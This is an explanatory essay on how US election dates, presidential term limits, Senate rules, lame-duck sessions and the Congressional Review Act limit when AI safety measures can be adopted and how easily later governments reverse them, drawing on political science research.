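# How elections and leaders' terms limit when AI safety policy can be decided

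## Which fixed dates govern AI policy, and who can decide what before them?

AI safety policy consists of the measures governments take to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government can require these companies to test models for dangerous abilities, report incidents, or admit outside auditors. It can also limit what they train or release, for instance by forbidding the release of a model that fails a test. Governments can also make agreements with each other so that limits in one country don't just move the work to another. Some advocates want such an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

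Several of these ideas were before the US Congress by late 2026. An analysis in the National Law Review describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She calls for enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a federal agency), independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports. House Democratic committee leaders had also asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Neither the framework nor the request has legal force by itself. Binding rules have to come from people with the authority to make them, and in the United States those people serve fixed terms of four years for a president, six for a senator, and two for a member of the House. Other countries have different election schedules, and some can move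 their election dates.

### Policy windows

A policy window is a limited period in which officials can adopt a proposal because a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Political scientists often use the term, which comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon saw three streams of activity running through government. The problem stream holds the conditions that policymakers have come to regard as problems they should solve. In the policy stream, officials, academics and advocates work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. The streams mostly run independently. Experts may refine an auditing scheme for years while nobody in power takes an interest, and an election decided by food prices may still change who chairs the committee that handles AI.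 Kingdon called people who spend their time and money trying to join the three streams "policy entrepreneurs".

Kingdon was explaining how an issue reaches the government's agenda, not how it becomes law. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews the later research that separated the two. Herweg and colleagues (2015) proposed an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a solution to produce a proposal, followed by a decision window, in which supporters have to get that proposal adopted. Vetoes and party numbers matter mainly in the decision window. Øvald (2024) revised the model so that the agenda window produces only a commitment to do something, and politicians settle the content afterwards by bargaining.

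Elections, changes of administration, annual budgets and the expiry of laws that Congress has to renew all open policy windows at predictable times, so anyone can look up the date and prepare a draft. Other windows open without notice after a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws attention to a problem. An AI system causing obvious damage to a hospital network could be one. Birkland (1998), whose work Signé summarises, found that focusing events do not automatically open a window, and that much depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. The Commons Library, a collection of material for campaigners, says in its summary of Kingdon that a window can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or supporters never settle on a single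 alternative.

Some kinds of attention to AI count more than others in the problem stream. Schiff (2024), also in Signé's review, found that social media attention to AI generally shaped what Congress took up. However, the effect appeared when the public discussed AI's economic side and not when it discussed ethics.

The framework is popular but rather loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply it, and they acknowledge the complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. Windows are easier to identify after a law has passed than before. Dated windows are a partial exception because the date is certain, but a date supplies only the politics, and a window also needs a problem and a proposal.

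### The filibuster, the veto and must-pass bills

To become a federal statute, a bill must pass both chambers of Congress with the same text. A simple majority is enough in the House. In the Senate, a minority can use the filibuster to keep most bills from reaching a final vote.

The rule behind it is Senate Rule XXII. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that the Senate has no ordinary motion that lets a simple majority end debate and pass a bill. Supporters must invoke cloture, a formal limit on debate. Sixteen senators file a motion, and the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards. Three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow a successful vote. Opponents can usually force this procedure twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and once on the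 bill itself, so even a bill with 60 firm supporters may take the Senate a week or more.

Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, notes that a minority can block a bill just by voting against cloture, without a marathon speech. The Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes for cloture. A simple majority is enough for nominations and certain budget measures. It can also in effect override the Senate's rules by voting to set a new precedent, although formally changing the rules requires two-thirds of those voting to agree to end debate. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts five approaches to reform under discussion.

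A bill that passes Congress goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. After a veto, Congress can enact the bill if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber support it. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators. If the president does nothing while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without a signature. If the president does nothing and Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return, the bill does not become law. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it.

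The other route is for members to attach a measure that might fail alone to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact each year. The main examples are the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, and the appropriations acts, which fund the government. The attached measure needs the same votes as any other statute, but a member who dislikes it has to weigh it against the whole package. A president faces the same choice, because the Constitution doesn't allow a veto of single provisions.

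Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Supporters of preemption have recently tried to pass it as part of larger bills. In 2025 they put a moratorium on state AI enforcement into a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"*, by the law firm Jones Walker (2026), reports that a later attempt to use the defence bill also failed after resistance from both parties.

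### The instruments compared

Statutes are only one way to make policy. A president can issue an executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies. An agency can make a rule that binds companies if a statute already gives it the power. The president can also make a treaty with other countries, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or an executive agreement, which does not. The durations below are rough, since the law sets few of them and a crisis can shorten most.

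| Instrument | Who must agree | How long it usually takes | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Majorities in both chambers, normally with 60 senators willing to end debate, plus the president; or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Months to several years | A later Congress and president, by a new statute; courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| Must-pass bill | The same people, voting on a whole package | Up to a year, against a deadline known in advance | The same people; many spending provisions lapse with the fiscal year |
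| Agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment and White House review | One to three years, sometimes longer | The agency, through a new rule; Congress and the president, by statute; courts |
| Executive order | The president | Days to months | Any later president, alone and at once; Congress, by statute; courts |
| Executive agreement | The president and the foreign government | Months to years of negotiation, then little delay | Usually a later president; the other government |
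| Treaty | The president, the foreign government and two-thirds of the senators present | Years | In practice a president using the treaty's withdrawal terms, though lawyers dispute whether the president may act alone; the other government |

An executive order cannot create a new legal duty for private companies unless the Constitution or a statute supplies the authority. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the development of a voluntary framework with frontier developers. Jones Walker points out that the order, like the administration's other AI instruments, stays in force whoever controls Congress. An executive agreement has a similar limit. The president can promise another government that the United States will inspect large training runs, but if no existing statute lets officials enter a company's data centre, Congress would have to pass one.

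Congressional committees can also hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Subpoenas are legally binding orders to testify or hand over records.

### Two kinds of lame duck

The Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so he cannot be elected president again. Changing this limit would require two-thirds of each chamber of Congress to propose a new amendment and 38 of the 50 states to ratify it.

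Trump has been a lame duck since his second term began, in the broad sense of a president who cannot or will not serve another term. Americans also use the expression more narrowly, for a president whose successor has already won the election, and in that sense he becomes a lame duck in November 2028.

A lame-duck session is a meeting of the outgoing Congress between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Members who have just lost their seats can still vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) counts 25 such sessions since 1935. They used to be occasional, but both chambers have held one after every congressional election since 2000, and Congress does a good deal of its routine lawmaking in them. From 2000 to 2024, these sessions produced 49 regular appropriations acts and 26 continuing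 resolutions, which are stopgap laws that fund the government when the regular acts are late. Congress has also used them to pass the annual defence bill.

The session that began on 9 November 2026 is one of these. When it ends, every bill that has not passed lapses, and sponsors must reintroduce any they still want to pursue. This applies, for instance, to the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. The bill would have NIST write standards for identifying and controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

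### The calendar to January 2029

Government funding at the time of the midterms ran to 11 December 2026, which put a budget deadline inside the lame-duck session. After that, Congress must pass either appropriations or another stopgap by 1 October each year, when the federal fiscal year starts.

The Democratic National Committee approved six early primaries for the 2028 presidential race. Primaries are state elections in which voters help choose a party's candidate. Iowa Public Radio's *DNC approves 2028 presidential nominating cycle, leaving Iowa out* (2026) gives the date of each. All six come before Super Tuesday, when a large group of states votes on the same day. Republicans will begin in Iowa and go on to New Hampshire, Nevada and South Carolina, according to Frontloading HQ's *Iowa Republican caucuses remain at the head of the 2028 presidential primary* (2026).

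| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Government funding in force at the midterms expires |
| 3 January 2027 | The 119th Congress ends and the 120th begins |
| 1 October 2027 | Fiscal year 2028 begins |
| 22 January 2028 | Democratic primary in South Carolina |
| 1 February 2028 | Democratic primary in Nevada |
| 8 February 2028 | Democratic primary in New Hampshire |
| 15 February 2028 | Democratic primary in New Mexico |
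| 22 February 2028 | Democratic primary in Michigan |
| 29 February 2028 | Democratic primary in Virginia |
| 1 October 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins |
| 7 November 2028 | Election of the president, the whole House and about a third of the Senate |
| 3 January 2029 | The 121st Congress begins |
| 20 January 2029 | Trump's term ends at noon and the next president takes office |

The new Congress has a little over a year between its first day and the first Democratic primary. The next Congress, elected in November 2028, takes its seats 17 days before the inauguration, so any bill it passes before noon on 20 January goes to Trump.

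## How does the time left in office change what leaders will do?

Researchers have studied how the time left in office affects what leaders do, mostly in the United States and with evidence from trade bills, peace agreements and ordinary federal rules rather than AI. Some of the findings probably apply to AI policy too, because politicians respond to elections whatever the subject, but others depend on how voters felt about tariffs or a particular enemy.

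### New presidents and experienced ones

Paul Light's *The President's Agenda* (1982), a study of domestic policy from Kennedy to Carter, describes how presidents lose influence as they gain competence. Their influence declines because their party usually loses seats in the midterms, their approval ratings fall, and members of Congress start planning for the next president. Meanwhile, they and their staff learn how the agencies work, whom to trust and which proposals are likely to fail. Presidents therefore have the most influence early on, when they know the least about using it. If they wait until they understand a subject, they may no longer be able to get a bill through.

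Light's pattern, in which presidents lose influence as they learn the job, is an argument for drafting AI legislation before an inauguration. A new White House staff could hardly design an auditing regime for frontier models in its first three months, but it could adopt one that a Senate committee had already written. Trump doesn't quite fit the pattern, because for a while in his second term he had a new president's influence along with four years' experience of the job.

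Congressional votes give some support to the idea that presidents have an early advantage, or honeymoon. The magazine Pacific Standard describes research by the political scientist Casey Dominguez on presidents from Kennedy through Clinton. On average, Congress went along with them 88 percent of the time in their first 100 days, 78 percent in the second hundred and 74 percent in the third. The rate was 65 percent in years without an inauguration. But the advantage appeared only where the other party controlled the chamber. When their own party controlled it, presidents did no better in the first 100 days than in similar periods of later years.

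Other researchers disagree about how general this is. John Frendreis and colleagues at Loyola University Chicago looked much further back in a 2001 paper and reached a different conclusion. Beckmann and Godfrey (2007), in *The Policy Opportunities in Presidential Honeymoons*, concluded that new presidents do have a real policy opportunity. Success rates are also a crude measure, because presidents choose what to ask for and may start with bills they expect to win.

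If new presidents do get a honeymoon, the next one starts on 20 January 2029. Dominguez's evidence suggests it would help a president who faced an opposition Congress more than one whose party held both chambers.

### How much divided government prevents

Until then, a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that Congress passed an average of 11.7 major laws in each two-year period of divided government, nearly as many as the 12.8 it passed under unified government. Mayhew counted 267 major laws enacted from 1947 to 1990, using journalists' year-end reviews of each session and the later judgments of policy specialists. The point in the presidential term mattered more than divided control, and Congress passed more major laws in the first two years of a term than in the last two.

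Mayhew's critics pointed out that a count of laws leaves out the bills that failed. If divided government coincides with many urgent problems, Congress might pass the usual number of laws and still leave more undone. To account for this, Sarah Binder (1999) used *New York Times* editorials to list the issues on the agenda, and found that Congress failed to resolve a larger share of them under divided government. George Edwards, Andrew Barrett and Jeffrey Peake (1997) also found that a greater number of important bills failed in those years, and that presidents opposed more of them.

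William Howell and colleagues (2000) separated laws by importance and found that divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent but made no clear difference to the number in the next tier. Mayhew extended his original count to 2002 in a second edition and kept his conclusion.

This evidence suggests that an AI bill's chances of passing depend a good deal on its size. A licensing system for all frontier models would be landmark legislation, which divided government probably makes less likely. A duty to report incidents, attached to the defence bill, is closer to the kind of law that Congress kept passing under divided government.

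Most of this research covers a period when the parties were less polarised than now, which is a reason to expect worse results today. But AI has not yet split Congress neatly by party. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state enforcement, a margin that would have been hard to imagine on abortion or taxes.

### Votes in the last two years of a Senate term

The evidence on how elections affect individual legislators is much stronger. In *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014) examined 29 final votes held between 1973 and 2005 on bills to liberalise trade, to see whether members of Congress became less willing to support such bills as an election approached.

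Because Senate terms are staggered, senators with different amounts of time left in office vote on the same bill on the same day. About a third face an election within two years, and the rest have longer. Comparing one senator's vote in 1975 with another's in 1995 couldn't isolate the effect of time left, because the economy, the president and the bills all changed in between. The election schedule for each seat is fixed, so senators can't arrange to be far from an election whenever an awkward bill comes up. Conconi and colleagues also adjusted for other differences among the senators, including party, age, and the balance of exporting and import-competing jobs in their states.

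Senators in the last two years of a term were 8.1 percentage points less likely to support a bill than those in the first two. Average predicted support was 84 percent. The paper reports the effect as about 10 percentage points, but that figure is 8.1 divided by 0.84, so it is a relative drop of about 10 percent. Senators in the middle two years voted much like those in the first two. House members, who always have an election within two years, were less supportive than senators overall, but did not differ reliably from senators facing election at the same time.

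Because the three groups might have contained different sorts of senators, Conconi and colleagues also followed the same senators from vote to vote. They found that support for trade bills fell by about 9 points in the last two years of a senator's term. Hillary Clinton, for example, voted on six trade bills during her first term as a senator from New York. She supported the four that came up in the first four years and opposed the two that came up in the last two.

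If senators shift because they want to win again, those who are retiring or hold safe seats should not shift. Retiring senators showed no significant change over their terms, and neither did senators who had won their seats by more than 60 points. Both groups are small, and the safe seats make up only 4.9 percent of the observations, so the test could have missed a modest shift. The Senate held two of the votes in lame-duck sessions, in December 1974 and December 1994, and none of the senators who had just lost their seats voted against the bills, which also hints at an electoral motive.

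An approaching election could easily have the opposite effect on an AI safety bill. Trade agreements threaten particular factories and their workers, who notice, while the gains are spread over millions of shoppers. Even senators from states where most jobs were in exporting industries turned against trade before elections. Earlier studies that Conconi and colleagues review found that senators' overall records move closer to their constituents' preferences before elections, so if voters want limits on AI companies, an approaching election should make senators more willing to impose them. It could also make senators more afraid of a company-funded campaign against them. On AI, as on trade, senators would plausibly avoid whatever they expect to lose them votes, and do so more as the election gets closer.

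When the new Congress begins in January 2027, the whole House and the senators who won in 2022 will have two years left in their terms. Senators who won full terms in November 2026 don't face voters again until 2032, so they would find it easier to support a useful but unpopular measure, such as overriding a well-liked state law in exchange for a federal standard.

Presidents feel the same pressure, although the evidence is anecdotal. Conconi and colleagues recall that Barack Obama attacked the North American Free Trade Agreement during his 2008 campaign and later admitted that his rhetoric had been "overheated and amplified". In September 2012, less than two months before he stood for re-election, he filed a trade complaint against China on a day when he was campaigning in Ohio.

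### A president who cannot run again

Since January 2025, Trump, like a retiring senator, has been able to make decisions that voters dislike without risking his own reelection. If the result for senators extends to presidents, a president in his last term should be able to adopt policies whose drawbacks come early and whose benefits come late. Many AI safety measures fit this pattern. For example, slowing the release of a profitable model has an immediate cost, while the benefit is a prevented accident, which nobody sees.

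Some research on state governors suggests that a last term affects executives too. Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) compared governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those barred by a term limit. Taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor reached the limit. Leaders who no longer need votes can do more of what they personally want, so a last term could help or hurt AI safety policy, depending on the leader's own views.

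People who expect a lot from last-term presidents often add that these presidents care about their legacy. A president with no more elections to win may want a historic achievement, and an agreement with a major rival is one of the few that a president can pursue without Congress at every step. But concern for legacy can also favour building over restraint, since a president might prefer to be remembered for record investment in data centres. A last-term president also still has to consider the party and allies who want to run next.

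However, a last term weakens the president's bargaining position, because members of Congress will need the next president's help more than this one's. The president's threats and promises of future favours lose value as the term runs out.

Foreign governments make a similar calculation, based on whom they expect to take office next. A government has a reason to wait if it thinks the successor will offer better terms, and to settle quickly if it fears a harsher successor and believes the agreement will last. A president who is visibly eager for a legacy may also concede more, because the other side knows about the deadline too.

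We can't yet tell how these pressures balance, because the two-election limit has applied to only seven presidents, including Trump, and their circumstances were very different. Still, the loss of leverage probably matters most for laws and treaties, which need votes in Congress, and less for executive orders and executive agreements. If so, presidents are likely to rely more on these orders and agreements in their last two years, even though a successor can undo them most easily.

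### Why a hawk can make peace

Some leaders can make a surprising decision more easily than others with the same time left in office. According to the "Nixon to China" argument, a hawk, who favours confrontation with rivals, can win public support for a compromise more easily than a dove, who favours cooperation. The argument is named after Richard Nixon, an anti-communist president who went to China in 1972.

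Suppose a president announces an agreement with a rival. Voters can't judge it directly because they will never see the president's intelligence reports and expert advice, but they know roughly what the president wanted beforehand. A dove would have liked an agreement even if the rival were no more trustworthy than before, so voters learn very little from the announcement. A hawk would have needed a strong reason, so voters can infer that one exists, and they support the same terms more than if a dove had proposed them.

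Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) turn this reasoning into a model in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, a draft of an article they published in 1998. The policy is a number x, with higher values more hawkish. A voter's preferred policy is c + γ, where c is the voter's own taste and γ represents outside circumstances, such as how dangerous the rival is, that shift everyone's preference by the same amount. The party in office prefers its own c plus γ plus ε, where ε reflects its internal politics. The party knows γ and ε, but voters know only the party's usual position and what it has proposed.

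In a simplified version of the model, the party proposes exactly what it wants, whereas in the full model it also adjusts the proposal to improve its chance of winning. The gap x − c then equals γ + ε, and voters have to guess how much of it comes from circumstances. If γ and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero, the best guess of γ is k(x − c), where k is the variance of γ divided by the sum of the variances of γ and ε. Suppose, for illustration, that k = ½, the median voter is at 0, the hawkish party is at 2 and the dovish party is at −2. The party in office proposes −3, a large concession, and then faces the other party in an election.

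| | Hawkish party proposes −3 | Dovish party proposes −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the proposal and the party's usual position | −5 | −1 |
| Voters' estimate of γ | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Policy the median voter now prefers | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Distance from there to the proposal | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance from there to the policy expected of the other party | 2 | 2 |
| Election | The hawks win | The doves lose |

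A mild concession of −1 would survive the election whichever party proposed it. The hawk has an advantage only with big changes, which matches one of Cukierman and Tommasi's main results. Their other conditions are that the leader knows more than the public, the policy needs majority approval, and voters must decide before they can see how it turns out. A later version of the work, *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1997), adds that such reversals are uncommon because they tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances.

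AI meets these conditions fairly well. Governments can see classified test results, and most of the consequences of a decision about frontier models would come after the next election. If a politician who had always opposed AI regulation suddenly proposed mandatory limits, voters would have some reason to think the danger was real. They might also suspect that large AI companies wanted rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford. In the model, that suspicion increases the variance of ε and lowers k, so voters learn less from the reversal. Leaders also have separate reputations for how they treat China and the AI industry. A tough record on China helps a president defend an agreement with Beijing, but it doesn't show voters that the technology is dangerous.

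### Doubts about the hawk's advantage

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) reviews the evidence and finds considerable support for the basic claim. In several studies, including survey experiments, the public backed cooperation with a rival more strongly when a hawk carried it out. Hawks may also gain votes by compromising, because this makes them look moderate.

Whether hawks make more agreements is less clear. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, note that some studies find leaders acting against type while others find them doing what their ideology predicts. They also argue that if hawks regularly made peace, voters would stop thinking of them as hawks, and the advantage would disappear. Scholars also disagree about who counts as a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi count Anwar Sadat of Egypt as one, presumably for the war he launched against Israel in 1973,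 while Goldfien calls him a dove because he kept seeking a settlement before and after the war.

*The Ratification Premium* agrees that a dovish president has a credibility gap when proposing arms reductions, but argues that endorsements from well-informed legislators can close it. A senator with a hawkish record who has read the intelligence can reassure voters in a way the president can't. Such senators can ask for concessions in return, which are the premium in the title. A future president who wanted an AI treaty and had a reputation for being soft on China would have to make such concessions. If every senator voted, the 56 Democrats in the Senate of January 2027 would need 11 Republicans to approve a treaty.

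Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. A leader who doesn't answer to voters has no need to persuade them, so the leader's own desire for an agreement matters more, and doves want one more than hawks do. The best pairing would therefore be an elected hawk and an unelected dove, and each side should prefer the other to have that kind of leader. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists", because they could do what people on the left only talked about.

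Goldfien tests this on two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. In the Egyptian-Israeli case, Menachem Begin, a hard-line Israeli prime minister, gave up the whole Sinai peninsula. Many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin accepted this, there could be no alternative, and 75 percent supported the Camp David accords just before parliament voted on them. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, needed public support much less. Security men broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem, and when foreign ministers resigned over the negotiations, he continued without them.

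Goldfien's two cases make it plausible that pairing an elected hawk with an unelected dove helped, but because both ended in agreement, they can't show how often such pairs met and failed. Goldfien suggests studying all rivalries next. If the theory is right, an agreement with China on AI would depend on whether the American president could convince voters and whether the Chinese leader wanted it, and much less on the Chinese leader's standing with the public. Israelis judging the Camp David agreement could see Sinai on a map and later watch whether Egypt attacked. Compliance with a limit on AI training would be much harder for the public to observe, so voters would have to rely on the leader's word for longer.

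### Agencies that wait for a better moment

Agency officials, like presidents and legislators, time their decisions. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (Potter, 2017) argues that agencies choose how fast to work on rules, so delays that people often blame on procedure or incompetence can be deliberate. Officials hurry to finish a rule when Congress, the president and the courts are likely to accept it. When they expect resistance, they slow down and wait for a better political climate. Potter tested this with more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, comparing how long each took with the political climate at the time.

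This finding is one of the most likely to carry over to AI, because it covers so many agencies and subjects. It applies only when an agency has a rule to write, and few statutes now give agencies power over frontier models. But officials can time other work in the same way. NIST could publish a testing standard quickly while the White House supports it, or keep a draft under discussion until after an election. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. Potter notes that agencies also have procedural tools other than timing for protecting a rule.

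Congress can make agencies write rules sooner by putting a deadline in the statute. *A Race for the Regs* argues that lawmakers do this especially when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. They trust the current president's agencies to write the rules they want, but they know an election could soon put someone else in charge.

A Democratic Congress writing an AI bill for Trump's signature would not trust his agencies to fill in the details, which gives it a reason to put more of the requirements into the statute. It would also have to choose a deadline for the final rules without knowing who would win the 2028 election. If the bill required the rules by mid-2028, Trump's appointees would write them, and if it allowed until late 2029, the next president's would.

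## Why are decisions made late in a term often reversed?

Officials who expect opponents to take over have a reason to finish their work first. American journalists call the results "midnight" rules. O'Connell (2008), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, tested whether the rush is real, using reports from 1983 to 2003 in which federal agencies listed their work on rules. For ten agencies, she compared how many rulemakings they completed between 1 November and 19 January in different years, adjusting for which party held the presidency and Congress. They completed about 42 percent more at the end of an administration than in the same weeks of other years. (Her estimate is 0.353 on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.353 is about 1.42.)

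Agencies hurry because a finished rule is harder to undo. A new administration can withdraw an unfinished rule for almost any reason without asking the public. To rescind a finished one, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. The ten agencies' average time to finish a rule ranged from 244 days at the Commerce Department to 761 days at Health and Human Services. On those figures, Commerce, which contains NIST and controls chip exports, could begin an AI rule early in 2028 and still finish before the inauguration.

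New presidents know about midnight rules and move quickly against them. Hours after George W. Bush's inauguration in 2001, his chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to withdraw rules that were awaiting publication and to delay published rules that had not yet taken effect. As transportation secretary in 1992, Card had himself proposed looser limits on truck drivers' hours in the last months of George H. W. Bush's presidency, and Clinton's officials dropped the proposal two weeks after taking office.

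Agencies may also hurry to finish rules before control of Congress changes. Clinton's cabinet departments finished slightly more rulemakings at the end of 1994, after Republicans won the midterms, than at the end of any other year of his presidency, including the last. The weeks before Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 are a similar period. But 1994 is only one case, and O'Connell found no clear effect after adjusting for other factors.

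O'Connell did not measure whether midnight rules last less time than other rules. There are good reasons to expect that they do, since the officials who wrote them have left and few people have adapted to them yet. But a president who expects a friendly successor has less need to hurry, so late decisions probably include many that the next government opposes. That government would have tried to reverse some of them even if they had been made earlier.

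New administrations have also become better at reversing their predecessors' rules. *Regulation in Transition* (Davis Noll and Revesz, 2019) describes how Trump's first administration suspended final rules and asked courts to pause lawsuits against Obama's rules to avoid having to defend those rules. The paper concludes that a president now needs re-election to leave a lasting regulatory legacy.

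### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can also cancel rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, before the rule can take effect. Members then have 60 days, not counting long breaks, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, 30 members can force the resolution out of committee. The Act also limits Senate debate to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster, as Roll Call's *Biden rules issued from now on vulnerable to repeal if he loses* (2024) notes. If a simple majority in each chamber supports the resolution and the president signs it, the rule is void.

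Once Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not reissue it or issue a "substantially similar" one unless Congress passes a new law that allows it, according to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*. Restoring a rule that a bare majority cancelled may therefore require a new law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules. The Democratic Congress of 2027 could pass one against an AI rule from the Trump administration, but Trump would probably veto it. The Act matters most after a change of president because of its look-back period. If an agency submits a rule when either chamber has fewer than 60 working days left in its session, the next session of Congress gets a full new period to review it. That period begins on the 15th working day of the new session, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional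 Review Act* explains. The look-back was meant to stop agencies from submitting rules too late for members to consider them, but it also lets a new president sign a resolution that the old one would have vetoed. American Action Forum, a think tank, observes that repeals usually happen when the White House has changed parties and the new president's party holds both chambers.

Nobody can be sure when the look-back period starts until the session is over, because it depends on how many days Congress meets. In June 2024 Roll Call reported that the period had already begun, unless Congress added working days. The Congressional Research Service's *CRA Lookback Period Currently Estimated to Begin in August 1 Time Frame* estimated a start around 1 August, and American Action Forum put it at 16 August. An agency that issued a rule in July 2024 would have thought at the time that the rule was open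 to repeal, and by the end of the year that it was safe. If Congress follows a similar calendar in 2028, AI rules that agencies finish after about July will be open to repeal early in 2029.

### The broadband privacy rules

On 27 October 2016, twelve days before the presidential election, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted privacy rules for internet providers. Providers would have needed a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing history. In December, the law firm WilmerHale advised in *The Regulatory Transition* (2016) that Congress could use the Congressional Review Act to overturn rules from Obama's last eight months in office. The FCC had proposed its rules that spring, so it would have had to adopt them within about two months to protect them from the Act.

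Senator Jeff Flake, a Republican, introduced a resolution of disapproval on 7 March 2017. The Senate passed it 50 to 48 on 23 March, and the House passed it 215 to 205 on 28 March. Trump signed it on 3 April. The consent requirements had not yet taken effect, so providers had little to undo.

In December 2023 the FCC issued a rule on reporting data breaches, which the cancelled 2016 rules had also covered. Telecommunications companies sued, arguing that the new rule violated the bar on similar rules. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the FCC, reasoning that judges should compare a new rule with the whole of the cancelled one. Other courts could disagree, but under this ruling an agency could bring back one part of a cancelled AI rule, such as incident reporting. It would take a legal risk if it tried to restore the whole rule.

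### How officials and Congress adapted

Biden's officials tried to avoid the look-back period. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, describes an "April push" to publish important rules earlier in the last year of the term. Agencies also designed more rules so that if a court struck down one part of a rule, the rest would survive. Revesz ran the White House office that reviewed these rules, so he is assessing a strategy he helped carry out.

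In 2025 Congress found ways around this defence. When an agency has not submitted an action as a rule, members can ask GAO whether it should have. If GAO says yes, its opinion counts as the submission and the 60 days begin, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026). *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists one resolution against an April 2022 plan for the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* recounts that Republicans also used the Act against federal waivers for California's vehicle emissions standards, although GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the waivers were not rules. An agency that publishes guidance on AI testing without sending it to Congress could therefore leave it open to repeal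 for years.

### Executive orders that last, and one that didn't

A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but most orders survive. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) studied nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial orders. They revoked about 11 percent in the presidential term after the one in which they were signed, and revocation was around 4.5 percentage points more likely when the next president came from the other party. Many orders deal with routine administration, so a contested order on AI is probably more likely to be revoked than these averages suggest.

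Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, had earlier used survival analysis, a method for estimating how long things last, on executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Her results supported the theory that how long an order lasts depends partly on features fixed when the president signs it and partly on later politics. Orders that presidents issued during conflict with Congress lasted longer. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes this to better quality and wider agreement. If she is right, an AI order that Trump writes while facing a Democratic Congress might last longer than one he wrote before.

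These results are not very stable. Lowande and Poznansky corrected some errors in Thrower's data and found that many of her estimates changed size or direction depending on which other factors the model included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent. In their own model, presidents also appeared less likely to revoke orders from the end of a term, although timing was included only as a background factor. So whether an executive order is revoked may depend more on who the next president is than on how late in the term it was issued.

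Biden's Executive Order 14110 fits this reading, because he signed it on 30 October 2023, nearly 15 months before he left office. The order gave agencies many tasks on AI. Its main safety requirement used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, to make developers tell the government when they trained very large models (above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations) and share the results of safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, together with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. He had revoked 11 of Obama's orders on taking office in 2017, according to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*.

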